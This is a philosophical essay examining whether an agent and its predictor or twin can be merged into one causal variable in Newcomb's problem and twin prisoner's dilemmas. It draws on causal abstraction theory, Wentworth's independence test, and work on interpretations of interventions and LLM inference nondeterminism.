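Wentworth's test is that the low-level details of different components should be independent once we know the high-level variables. Astronomers treat a distant star as a point because its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass are all that matters far away. Given these, the churning plasma in one star carries approximately no information about the plasma in another. If L₁ and L₂ are the low-level details of two components and H₁ and H₂ their high-level descriptions, the condition is

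P(L₁, L₂ | H₁, H₂) = P(L₁ | H₁, H₂) × P(L₂ | H₁, H₂)

Now draw a box around one instance of the agent and describe it as a maximizer. This discards the structure of the calculation, but the other instance has exactly the same structure. Suppose eight different programs, all equally likely, would maximize the same objective. The high-level descriptions leave all eight possible. Reading the code of one instance then reveals which of the eight the other is running, so the instances share three bits of information that the high-level model lacks. In Wentworth's terms the abstraction "leaks". (He counts the structure of the program itself as a variable here. He compares the two instances to two organisms of one species, where the genome of one tells us about the genome of the other.)

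A box around both instances and their source code avoids this problem because it contains all the details they share. If we want to describe anything here as an agent, it has to be the pair. The pair must also maximize something, so a box around every running copy of an arbitrary script is not automatically an agent.

A chance match doesn't count as a leak. Replying to a comment, Wentworth compares it to two independent dice that come up the same. His procedure for checking is to work out star 1's high-level variables from its details, use them to predict star 2's high-level variables, and from those infer what one can about star 2's details. This should give the same result as inferring star 2's details directly from star 1's. The procedure still works if two stars happen to have matching solar flares, but it would fail if an astronomer could predict one star's flares from another's.

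Wentworth himself names two "glaring" problems. One is that the game's outcome depends only on what the instances do, not on how they compute it, so it is unclear why an agent that cares about the outcome should mind a leak about internal details. He tentatively replies that we want to treat the agent's behaviour as unknown to the agent, to avoid the paradoxes of self-prediction. The known correlation between the instances' internals then becomes evidence that their actions are correlated. He calls this reply hand-wavy and admits that he doesn't yet see why this particular kind of validity matters.

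The other problem is convergent evolution. Two agents might come to compute the same function with no correlation between their internals, in which case a box around either one doesn't leak. Wentworth defers here to Abram Demski's argument that decision theory should be concerned with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, and not necessarily with agents whose code happens to be identical.

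Demski's criterion and the independence test can give different answers. Suppose an agent ranks its options with bubble sort, and a predictor studies the agent and writes a quicksort program to predict its choice. The two programs agree for a very good reason: the predictor wrote one to match the other. But once we know that both rank the same options by the same scores, we can't learn anything about quicksort's splits from bubble sort's swaps. Wentworth's argument therefore gives no reason to merge the agent with the predictor, even though the predictor is excellent.

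His later notion of a natural latent doesn't obviously close either gap. A natural latent of two parts is a variable that makes them independent once its value is known, and that an observer can work out from either part alone. The source code of two identical instances would qualify, so the notion makes precise what they share. But the definition is still about information, so it doesn't explain why an agent should care about shared details that make no difference to the outcome, and it identifies nothing in common between the internals of two sorting programs that share only their behaviour.

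We can also stop the leak by keeping the full source code in the high-level model as a separate variable, a more detailed version of S. Given the code, learning the details of one instance adds nothing to what we know about the other. Separate boxes around A and P then satisfy the independence condition, and the model is essentially the unmerged one that a causal decision theorist uses. Under Wentworth's argument, the two instances have to share one box only if the high-level model has to leave out the code.

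Putting A and P in the same box does not guarantee that they can be merged into one two-valued variable. The combined variable can still need four values, one for each payoff. Independence concerns what we can infer about one component from another, whereas the agreement condition concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable. In the voting example, the group totals would remain a constructive abstraction even if independence failed. Voters in different groups might be siblings who nearly always vote alike, so the individual votes in one group would tell us about those in another even after we knew the totals. But setting the votes in a group would still affect the result only through that group's total.

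Wentworth's larger aim is to replace questions about what an agent should do with questions about when something can validly be described as an agent maximizing a given objective. He concludes that an agent may sometimes want to randomize, since randomness can make the details of one instance independent of another's. On this approach, an agent could therefore change whether it and its copy belong in the same box.

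### The criteria compared

The table gives the result of each criterion for the five pairs. "Merge" means that the two processes would go into one cluster.

| | Same text | Provably equal outputs | Same up to relabelling | Correlated internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | merge | merge | merge | merge |
| Recompiled program | only if the modeler compares source code | merge, given a proof that the compiler is correct | merge | merge |
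| Bubble sort and quicksort | separate | merge, if there are no ties and the agent finds the proof | merge, if there are no ties | separate |
| Calculator with reversed signs | separate | separate | merge | merge |
| Agreement by chance | separate | separate for the agent, merge for an observer who runs both | merge on a single input, separate if φ must survive a change of code | separate |

All four agree only on the exact copy. The calculators fail the test of provable equality, but an agent can still prove that one output is the negative of the other. Slepnev's procedure can use this as easily as an equality, because it searches for what an action implies about the winnings. An agent can choose an action if it can prove how the other output depends on its own.

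Relabelling with a fixed φ comes closest to what functional decision theory needs, because it includes a predictor who rewrites the agent's program and excludes a lucky guess. But it also counts two processes as the same if they have the same inputs and outputs for every relevant piece of code, even if they reach those outputs in entirely different ways. A defender of the theory who literally means "the same algorithm" has to add a condition on the intermediate steps.

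### How much freedom the maps may have

Philosophers of mind face a similar question about brains. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost everything would compute almost anything if running a computation required only some mapping from a system's physical states to the computation's states. The usual reply was that the mapping must also preserve causal and counterfactual relations between states. David Chalmers, for instance, required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those between the parts of the computation.

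In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a system as running an algorithm if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of the system after some lossless translation into new variables. The definition depends on which translations are allowed, which could include every invertible function or only, say, the linear ones.

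In one example, someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One circuit checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. Another checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, and copies this answer to its output. The second circuit has no part that records whether the second pair matches. But a modeler can introduce a new variable for whether the circuit's two intermediate values are equal, which is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Described in the new variables, the second circuit is the same as the first.

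The translation makes interventions more complicated. Setting the result for the first pair in the new description means changing two mechanisms of the actual circuit at once, replacing one with a constant and the other with a new function of the second pair alone. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people will deny that the second circuit really runs the first one's algorithm.

Neural networks still give a reason to allow some translation. Researchers looking for the pair-comparing algorithm in a network trained on this task could not find it when they treated groups of neurons as variables. They found it after rotating the space of activations in a layer, which is a linear translation.

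If any translation is allowed, the claim that a network runs an algorithm becomes trivial again. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under some translation. The assumptions are roughly that the network solves the same task as the algorithm, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has layers that lose no information. The required translations can be very complex. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible neural networks, although they knew the translations existed.

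The theorem requires the network to solve the same task as the algorithm, so it does not imply that the US economy runs the agent's algorithm. It threatens the distinction between algorithms that do the same task. If a network sorts correctly and meets the other assumptions, a modeler whose translations are unrestricted can describe it as running bubble sort under one translation and quicksort under another. "The same algorithm" then means only "the same inputs and outputs". If the modeler may also relabel the outputs freely, case by case, the coin that landed heads belongs in the cluster again.

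Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition, strange translations included, as a minimal notion of what it is to run an algorithm, because any translation gives a correct map of how one could control the system in principle. They restrict what counts as an explanation instead. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning, rather than explain one fixed set of outputs, and a translation that doesn't match how the system works helps little with that. For example, if a child who solves the picture task with faces really compares the pairs in the way the first circuit does, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too.

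Decision theory can use the same standard. An agent needs to know what the other process would output in unobserved cases, including the case where the agent's own code is different. A mapping constructed afterwards to fit the recorded outputs gives no information about these cases, while a copied program or a working compiler does. This is a good reason to exclude coins and economies. But Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the purpose of the explanation. MacAskill could fairly reply that a standard that varies with our purposes is not the objective fact about algorithms that functional decision theory seemed to require.

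The definition from Geiger and colleagues also makes it easier for the merge to qualify because it allows the state map to be partial. Beckers and Halpern require the map to cover (2,1) and (1,2), but under the looser definition a modeler can send (1,1) to X = 1 and (2,2) to X = 2 and leave the mismatched pairs unmapped. The interventions that produce those pairs then have no counterpart in the merged model, every remaining comparison succeeds, and the two-valued merge counts as a constructive abstraction. Such omissions may be reasonable when explaining a network, but in Newcomb's problem they include (2,1), which two-boxers say the agent should aim for.

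## Imperfect predictions and near copies

Whichever rule is used to choose what goes into the cluster, merging A and P has so far required them to agree whenever nobody intervenes. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and representing its errors as a fault in the simulation made A and P sometimes disagree, so they could not be merged. But a predictor's errors can also arise after the simulation. For example, it might run an exact copy of the agent's code, and a clerk might then misread 1 printout in 100 before filling the box.

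### Errors after the simulation

Let Q be the choice the clerk reads off the printout, and let E be a background variable that is 1 if the clerk misreads it and 0 otherwise. A and P still copy S, and the winnings still depend on A and B. The other equations are:

- Q = P if E = 0, and the other choice if E = 1
- B = $1,000,000 if Q = 1, and $0 if Q = 2

The high-level model replaces A and P with X and keeps Q as a separate variable, computed from X. A and P now agree in all four contexts, because the clerk's mistake affects neither of them. The synchronized interventions also leave the mistake in place. If the clerk misreads the printout, both (A,P) ← (1,1) and X ← 1 lead to an empty box and $0. The two models therefore agree in every context under the same three interventions as before, and the two-valued merge is a τ-abstraction even though the final prediction is sometimes wrong.

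| Clerk | Probability | W under X ← 1 | W under X ← 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads correctly | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| misreads | 0.01 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| average | | $990,000 | $11,000 |

These averages and the break-even accuracy of 50.05 per cent are the same as in the evidential calculation, but here they come from setting X, not from treating the choice as evidence.

The merged model now includes the $1,001,000 outcome, but an agent that takes both boxes gets it only if the clerk happens to misread. The agent cannot get it by choosing differently from its simulation. The modeler still has to leave out interventions such as (A,P) ← (2,1).

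A predictor could be just as accurate without simulating anybody. If 99 per cent of Scots took one box and 99 per cent of English people took both, it could predict from nationality alone. There would be no second run of the agent's code to merge with A, and setting A would not change what is in the box. A functional agent should take both boxes from this predictor and one box from the predictor with the clerk, although both predictors are right 99 per cent of the time.

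### Errors inside the simulation

The clerk's error is easy to separate from the simulation because the simulation itself is exact. Copies of a program can also start to differ while they run. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model answered the same request 1,000 times, always picking the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The answers differed because servers process varying numbers of requests together, which changes the order of additions and hence the rounding. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models in two number formats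 and found that between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text. On a set of programming tasks, one model wrote identical text in both formats only 26.2 per cent of the time, but its programs had the same test outcome 97.6 per cent of the time. On school mathematics, though, switching formats changed whether that model's final answer was correct for 19 per cent of the problems. For Newcomb's problem only the final choice has to match, so two copies can word their reasoning differently and still count as one causal variable.

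If the final choices sometimes differ, the exact merge fails. Beckers and colleagues measure the size of the error. The modeler picks a distance between high-level states and, for each allowed intervention, compares the state translated from the low-level model with the one the high-level model predicts. The score, which is zero for an exact τ-abstraction, can be either the largest distance in any context or the average distance over contexts for the worst intervention.

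Suppose the earlier fault, which flips the simulation's output, has a probability of 1 per cent, and the merged model ignores it but represents the source code correctly. Distance is measured by winnings. When nobody intervenes, the merged model is off by $1,000,000 in every faulty context, because one-boxing code wins nothing instead of $1,000,000 and two-boxing code wins $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. The worst-case distance is therefore $1,000,000, but the average is $10,000.

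An average error of this size does not change the ranking. The merged model predicts $1,000,000 for one-boxing agents and $1,000 for two-boxing agents, while their true averages are $990,000 and $11,000. Even with a 19 per cent fault rate, one-boxing agents would still average more, with $810,000 against $191,000.

Beckers and colleagues also define a version of τ-abstraction that compares probability distributions instead of individual contexts. This version doesn't make the merge exact, because setting X to the value it already has must change nothing, but the synchronized interventions still override the fault.

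A small distance can also be misleading. Suppose X copies P and the high-level model does include the fault. The winnings it predicts are then off by at most $1,000 in every context and under every intervention, including those that make A and P differ. That error is small next to a million dollars, and no context or intervention has to be excluded to achieve it. But the winnings under A ← 1 and A ← 2 differ by exactly $1,000, so the approximation is too coarse to settle whether the agent should take the second box. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the modeler because researchers care about different variables, and a one-boxer and a two-boxer could reasonably disagree about it.

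They also let the modeler assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest, because a heater with a fan will probably warm the room evenly. A defender of the merge could likewise say that X ← 2 nearly always means (2,2) and hardly ever (2,1). The fan is a known mechanism that makes even heating likely when somebody uses the heater. The shared source code makes the choice and the simulation likely to match when nobody intervenes or when somebody changes the code, but not when somebody changes A alone.

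### A twin that may not be a copy

In the twin dilemma, the agent may be unsure whether the other player runs the same algorithm at all. Let p be the probability that it does. If so, the modeler merges the two choices, and defecting costs the agent $999,000, the difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000. If not, the choices are separate, and defecting gains $1,000 whatever the other player does. Cooperating is better when

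p × $999,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

which holds when p is above 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. Pragmatic functional decision theory gave the same threshold for Newcomb's problem when the baseline was an empty box.

The 50.05 per cent threshold is the same condition in another form. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent exactly with probability p and otherwise tosses a coin. It is right with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which is 0.5005 when p is 0.001. An accuracy of 99 per cent corresponds to p = 0.98.

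The threshold is this low because cooperating gives the other player far more than defecting gives the agent. In general, if cooperating gives the other player b, defecting gives the agent g, and p is the agent's probability that the other player is a copy, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p × b > g. With b = $2,000 and g = $1,000, p would have to be more than 50 per cent.

This calculation is for an agent that already accepts the merge for exact copies, which a causal decision theorist does not.

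MacAskill objects that, as a predictor becomes more sophisticated, functional decision theory must at some point switch suddenly from two-boxing to one-boxing. The objection is somewhat weaker if the agent is uncertain how the predictor works. If p is the agent's probability that its choice and the prediction are one variable, one-boxing's advantage is p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. This rises smoothly with p, so the recommendation changes only where the two options are worth the same. But for an agent that knows exactly how the predictor works, p is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change to the predictor could switch p between them.

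### Agents that approximate the same theory

The forum post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* considers two agents that both try to follow functional decision theory, or the closely related updateless decision theory, but are not copies of each other. Neither can compute exactly what the ideal theory recommends, so each uses shortcuts, such as estimating expected utilities from random samples. The author treats a decision theory as an enormous table that lists an action for every situation. The two agents' different shortcuts make their tables differ somewhere, so the author gives each agent's theory its own node in the causal graph. A third node, for the ideal theory, has arrows to both.

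An agent that sets its own node leaves its twin's node unchanged, so it defects. But the two choices are still correlated, because both depend on the ideal. The author therefore proposes keeping the idea that an agent is an algorithm, but having the agent condition on its algorithm's output instead of intervening on it.

Suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that it and its twin each independently follow the recommendation 90 per cent of the time. If the agent learns that it cooperates, the probability that its twin cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If it learns that it defects, the probability that its twin cooperates is 18 per cent.

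| What the agent does to evaluate an option | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| sets its own node | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| conditions on its own choice | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| imagines setting the ideal theory's node | $900,000 | $101,000 |

With these payoffs, conditioning favours cooperation once each twin follows the ideal more than about 51.6 per cent of the time. Conditioning needs only some similarity between the twins, whereas the author calls the effects that intervention relies on "brittle". The author compares a functional agent to a causal agent that counts a perfect physical duplicate as itself. The causal agent would cooperate with its duplicate, but it would defect if their rooms differed slightly in colour. An algorithm is less fragile because it can run in rooms of any colour, but any change to the algorithm itself would also lead the functional agent to defect. In *Cheating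 Death in Damascus*, an agent cooperates because its twin runs "(a close approximation of)" its algorithm, but the author finds no explanation there of why a close approximation would be enough.

Conditioning has a weakness of its own, which the author acknowledges by requiring that nothing "screens off" the correlation. The better the two agents understand their theory, the less evidence each agent's choice provides about the other's. If the agent in the example learns that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, its twin will cooperate with probability 90 per cent whatever the agent does. Defecting is then worth $1,000 more, even to an agent that conditions.

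Conditioning also raises the smoking lesion problem again. The author is not troubled by this, and appeals to the tickle defence. If the lesion works through an urge that the agent can notice, the urge is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds no more, so the agent can smoke. If the agent can't notice what is driving it, the author doubts that it is really choosing. But the defence relies on the urge screening off the lesion from the choice to smoke, and an agent with enough self-knowledge for that may also have enough to defect against its near copy.

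The author considers several ways to rescue intervention. The simplest is that the twins might be using the same approximation after all. The author accepts this in principle but replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and that the slightest difference is fatal, so the probability "would not suffice". The author gives no estimate, and with the usual payoffs the probability has to exceed only 0.1 per cent. If the twin were equally likely to use any of n approximations, including the agent's own, the probability would be high enough whenever n was below 1,000. It could be high enough even with infinitely many possibilities, because a few of them may have most of the probability, as when both players probably bought the same software. If different people built the two agents independently, the probability may well be below 0.1 per cent. With b = $2,000 and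 g = $1,000, it would have to exceed 50 per cent, and the author's claim would then be hard to dispute.

Caspar Oesterheld suggests that both agents might follow the ideal exactly in easy situations, including a standard prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it elsewhere. The author answers that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard situations in exactly the same place, since tables that differ in one entry are different nodes. This answer depends on using one node for a whole table. Yudkowsky and Soares use a separate node for each observation in the transparent Newcomb problem, and with separate nodes the twins could share the entry for this dilemma whatever they do in others. A commenter on the post objects more broadly that such nodes are practical constructions, which different agents may draw differently. Causal abstraction supports the commenter to some extent, because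 two programs can share a cluster without being identical. But they can't share a two-valued variable in an exact abstraction if they sometimes choose differently when nobody intervenes. The author also replies that real situations are messy and agents will rarely follow the ideal in them with anything near certainty. This reply doesn't depend on how the modeler draws the nodes.

Some ways of approximating a theory may be so natural that both agents would settle on them. The author thinks this would mainly strengthen the correlation between their choices, and so the case for conditioning. It would help an agent that intervenes only if both agents settled on exactly the same method, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up accuracy to match the other. Agents might also start from simple principles and build up towards the ideal instead of working down from it. Their choices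 might then be too weakly correlated even for conditioning to help, although the author sees no advantage for intervention in that case.

In the last proposal, which the author credits to Lukas Finnveden, each agent acts as if it set the ideal theory's node, because it knows that its twin's choice depends on that node. This gives the bottom row of the table. The author is unsure whether the effect would be real or only pretended, and argues that the reasoning undermines itself. An agent that imagines being the ideal expects its twin to imagine the same and therefore to cooperate. The agent can then gain an extra $1,000 by defecting, and since both agents reason this way, both defect.

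The author does not think any of this makes conditioning correct, because each theory does best by its own standard and there is no neutral measure of success. The author simply assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent, an assumption a causal decision theorist would reject.

The argument is weaker against predictors, because a predictor usually models the agent rather than the theory the agent is trying to follow. The predictor's model then depends on the agent's own approximation of the theory, including its shortcuts, so the author sees a good case that a functional agent should take one box. If the predictor is only a very good psychologist, the author thinks the agent might take both boxes.

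## Which interventions a decision can be taken to make

Even with an exact simulation, A and P can share a two-valued variable only if the modeler leaves out the interventions that make them differ. The definitions of abstraction permit this omission but don't justify it. For someone choosing between the boxes, the justification would have to come from what a decision can bring about.

### The argument from control

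Other causal models also leave out some interventions. Beckers and Halpern give lack of control as one reason to do so, and that reason seems to apply naturally to decision models.

An agent that decides by running an algorithm is limited in what it can do. At no step can it return 2 in front of the boxes and 1 in the predictor's machine, because both runs follow the same instructions on the same input. Suppose the agent reasons that the predictor has already finished, so that it is now safe to take both boxes. The simulation went through the same reasoning and also returned 2. The argument for the merge is then:

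1. A model for making a decision may leave out any intervention that no decision could amount to.
2. The agent decides by running an algorithm, and the simulation runs the same algorithm on the same input.
3. *(Disputed)* In deciding, the agent sets the output in both places, so its decision amounts to (A,P) ← (1,1) or (A,P) ← (2,2).
4. No decision therefore amounts to A ← 2 or (A,P) ← (2,1).
5. The modeler may therefore leave those interventions out, and A and P can be merged.

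Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. A causal decision theorist agrees that the two outputs always match, but explains the match by the common source code that produces them.

An appeal to feasibility doesn't establish premise 3 either. One-boxing code outputs 1, so running it can't produce either (2,2) or (2,1). If the modeler leaves out everything the code can't produce, the agent has only one option and nothing to decide. The argument therefore needs a sense of "can" in which a one-boxing program can take both boxes, but only if its simulation does too.

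An option may be open in the sense that the agent can't yet rule it out. Before it finishes deliberating, the agent doesn't know its output, but it knows that the simulation's output matches its own. It can therefore rule out (2,1), but not (1,1) or (2,2). This gives the two options that the merge needs, whether or not a deterministic program could have done otherwise. But this approach sorts outcomes by what the agent can rule out, as evidential decision theory does. A functional decision theorist still has to explain why the agent *sets* the simulation's output and doesn't merely learn it, especially since an agent could also be certain that its choice matches a symptom, as in a strict version of the smoking lesion.

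### The causal decision theorist's reply

The opposing argument also has one disputed premise:

1. An agent should judge each option by what would happen if it took that option.
2. The simulation has finished before the agent acts, and no physical act of the agent changes its output.
3. *(Disputed)* In deciding, the agent sets A and leaves P as it is, so taking both boxes amounts to A ← 2.
4. The restricted merge leaves out A ← 2.
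5. The restricted merge therefore leaves out one of the options that the agent has to judge.

The two arguments differ only on whether a decision sets the prediction P as well as the choice A. A causal decision theorist can therefore call the merge circular. The merged model favours taking one box because any change to the choice also changes the prediction. This model is justified only if a decision sets both, and anyone who believes that already has a reason to take one box.

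The charge also applies to the causal decision theorist, because nothing in the unmerged model identifies the agent's decision with A ← 2. But the unmerged model contains both A ← 2 and (A,P) ← (2,2), so both sides can state their view in it. The merged model can't express the causal decision theorist's view, so it is poorly suited to settling the question.

Schwarz defends the causal reading by appeal to ordinary English. If the opaque box is empty, it is natural to say that you would get an empty box if you took only that one, since nothing you do affects its content. He allows that a very reliable predictor may make a "backtracking" reading available, on which you would get a million because the predictor would have foreseen your choice. But he finds the ordinary reading much more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

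Schwarz also points out that if Yudkowsky and Soares really mean that you would get a million by taking one box, their theory is a special case of causal decision theory. The leading versions of causal decision theory already judge an act by what would be true if the agent performed it. Merging the two variables would make functional decision theory such a special case, since the agent would intervene on its choice by the usual rule, with X as the variable for that choice.

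He thinks the theory should drop such claims and ask only what would happen if functional decision theory *recommended* an act. His example is a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses to pay because agents who refuse are seldom threatened. But if the blackmailer correctly predicts a refusal, she makes no threat, and the agent has nothing to refuse. A variable that merges the refusal with the prediction would then stand for an act that never happens. The modeler would have to merge policies instead, as in the transparent Newcomb problem.

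A defender of the merge might point out that agents that treat their decision as setting both outputs leave with $1,000,000 and the others with $1,000. Schwarz replies that among agents whose boxes have the same content, those who take both always do better by $1,000. One-boxers do better only when we compare agents whose boxes differ because their dispositions differ. That comparison is the right one for an engineer choosing what code to give an agent, which amounts to S ← 1 or S ← 2. Applying it to an agent that already has its code assumes that deciding is more like S ← 2 than like A ← 2, which is again the disputed premise.

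### When an action counts as an intervention

The dispute is an instance of a general problem about causal models. Interventions are operations on a model, so applying them to actions in the world requires a rule for which actions count as which interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, call such a rule an interpretation. They work with probabilistic causal models but think the same considerations apply to models made of equations.

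They introduce the problem with an imagined dialogue. Sofia believes that Y causes Z and not the reverse, so she predicts that setting Z to 5 will not change Y's distribution. Her colleague Omar does something that makes Z equal 5, but Y is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on Y too. When another attempt gives the result she predicted, she accepts it as the intervention she had in mind and considers her model confirmed. She could have defended her model in the same way even if Z caused Y.

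Sofia follows what Jørgensen and colleagues call the circular interpretation, under which an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the result the model predicts for that intervention. They prove that under this interpretation, every model that fits what happens without intervention also makes correct predictions about interventions, so no experiment can refute such a model.

Suppose an experimenter waits until the simulation has output 1, then forces an agent with one-boxing code to take both boxes. The agent wins $1,001,000, but the merged model predicts $1,000 under X ← 2. A defender of the merge can make Sofia's move and say that this intervention was not X ← 2. If X copies A, the merged model can also reproduce the result with the double intervention (X ← 2, B ← $1,000,000). That describes the experimenter as changing the choice and filling the box, although nobody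 touched the box. The same defense would work for the backwards model, in which the winnings determine the box's contents, because that model also fits everything that happens without intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues then show that the circularity is hard to avoid. They list four requirements that look reasonable for any interpretation:

- An action that produces the result predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
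- One action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeler has included.
- An action that creates a dependency between variables that the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Their impossibility result is that any interpretation meeting all four conditions is the circular one, at least for actions that change the variables' distribution. So a defender of the merged model and a causal decision theorist who uses the unmerged one must each give up one of the four conditions if they want their model to be testable.

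Dropping the ban on double counting leads to a stricter interpretation. An action then counts as setting a variable whenever it gives the variable the required value, the model's usual equation would not have done so, and the action creates no forbidden dependency. The action may change other things too. Forcing a one-boxing agent to take both boxes therefore counts as X ← 2 as well as the double intervention. The merged model's prediction for X ← 2 is wrong, so the experiment refutes the model.

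The outcome is different if the experimenter forces a mixed group of agents, some with one-boxing code and some with two-boxing code, to take both boxes. The content of each agent's box still depends on that agent's code, but in the merged graph the code can affect the box only through X, which is now the same for everyone. Forcing the choice has created a dependency that the graph rules out, so it no longer counts as an intervention, and the result doesn't refute the merged model. An experimenter can prevent this dependency by testing the two kinds of agent separately.

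On another of Jørgensen and colleagues' interpretations, only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention counts. For example, if we ask how smoking affects the heart, we don't want to include participants who also start a rigorous exercise programme to make up for smoking. They compare this to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's approach, on which a statement about what would have happened under some condition is true if it holds in the most similar possible world where that condition is met.

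The answer then depends on how one measures simplicity. In their example, a figure can stand in any of six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the middle place brings a penalty and the other two bring a reward. A model that contains only "left" and "right" predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random, but wrong if the simplest way is to take the shortest walk, which always leads to the middle place.

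There are likewise several ways to make a one-boxing agent take both boxes. Forcing its choice is one local change, but the choice then no longer matches the agent's code. Changing the code before the simulation runs is also one change and keeps the two consistent, but it alters more of the past. Changing the outputs of both the agent and the simulation leaves the code alone but takes two changes. The agent wins $1,001,000 if the experimenter forces only its choice and $1,000 in the other two cases. Counting the interventions in a model doesn't help to choose between these options, because changing both outputs is one intervention in the merged model and two in the unmerged one. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that a measure taken from the model itself leads back to the circular interpretation.

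The formal theory of abstraction doesn't settle which intervention a decision makes. Its intervention map takes (A,P) ← (2,2) to X ← 2, but doesn't determine whether a decision is (A,P) ← (2,2) or A ← 2. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a regress in which knowing which actions count as high-level interventions requires knowing which count as low-level ones, and a more detailed model raises the same question again. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where it is clear what it means to set a neuron. If the agent and its simulation are programs, it is equally clear what it means for an outsider to overwrite an output, but the agent decides by running its program, not by overwriting its output.

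A model can be a τ-abstraction and still make wrong predictions about actions. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a variable that takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and a high-level model that encodes it as two independent binary digits. The low-level interventions set the number, which always fixes both digits together, and the high-level model is a τ-abstraction relative to these interventions. It predicts that setting only the second digit to 0 leaves the first equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under the stricter interpretation, setting the number to 1 counts as setting the second digit to 0, but it also makes the first digit 0, so the prediction fails. Similarly, the restricted merge is a τ-abstraction because its allowed interventions always fix A and P together.

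In this framework, the ordinary course of events never counts as an intervention. This also matters for Newcomb's problem, because to an outside observer, an agent that runs its code and takes a box is part of the ordinary course of events. With an exact simulation, the choice and the simulation always match, as (1,1) or (2,2), which fits the merged and the unmerged model equally well. Watching agents decide therefore can't show which intervention a decision resembles.

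### What an experiment could show

A causal decision theorist can at least describe an experiment that measures the effects of A ← 1 and A ← 2. MacDermott and colleagues propose a randomized trial in which an experimenter finds agents similar enough to the decision maker, randomly assigns each one an action and records what they win. The assignment has to come from outside the system so that the predictor can't foresee it. For a theory in which agents choose policies by their physical effects, the experimenter would assign decision rules instead of actions.

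Functional decision theory requires knowing the effects of a logical intervention, such as all copies of the agent's source code compiling differently. MacDermott and colleagues admit that the theory has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to determine those effects from observation and experiment. They think doing so would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

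The merge seems to avoid the problem, since (A,P) ← (2,2) is an ordinary physical intervention. An experimenter could overwrite the agent's output and the simulation's output with the same number. With agents that have one-boxing code, there are then three possible trials:

| What the experimenter assigns at random | Winnings when assigned 1 | Winnings when assigned 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, after the simulation has run | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
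| A and P together | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| S, before the simulation runs | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both sides can accept all these results, which follow from the unmerged model, but they disagree about which row an agent should consult. A functional decision theorist can object that the trial in the top row works only because the predictor can't foresee the assignment, whereas it does foresee the agent's decision. A causal decision theorist can answer that any trial isolates the effect of an act this way. Doctors assign a drug at random so that whatever would have led a patient to take it doesn't affect who gets it.

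The trial in the middle row also can't show that a decision changes A and P together, or that P belongs in the cluster, because the experimenter must choose P as the output to change along with A before running it. The trial measures only what happens when the two change together. The merge therefore makes the effects of X ← 2 measurable, but it doesn't explain how an agent could discover that its decision has those effects.

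MacDermott and colleagues suggest a substitute that requires neither interventions nor merging A and P. An evidential agent can learn what it needs by observing the choices and winnings of similar agents. If it evaluates whole policies without conditioning on what it has seen, it makes the same choices as functional decision theory in Newcomb's problem, the transparent version and the twin dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues think this version of evidential decision theory is probably adequate in practice, because it seems to differ from functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

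### An agent that may be the simulation

The causal decision theorist's argument assumes that the agent knows it is setting A. As Neal argued, an agent that might itself be the simulation doesn't know this. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this reasoning extends. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the original, then one-boxing is better on causal grounds by

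0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues stress that the agent can influence its physical choice or the prediction, "but not both". The agent therefore accepts that it sets only one of these variables, and the two don't need to be merged.

The merged model gives one-boxing an advantage of $999,000, exactly twice what the uncertain agent calculates. The intervention X ← 1 adds the effects of the two variables, whereas the uncertain agent averages them over two equally likely positions. Both methods rank the options the same way because the two effects don't interact.

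The same reasoning works in the transparent version. The predictor shows the simulated agent a full box, so an agent that sees a full box may be the simulation and therefore takes only that box. An agent that sees an empty box knows it is the original and takes both boxes. An agent that follows this policy wins $1,000,000.

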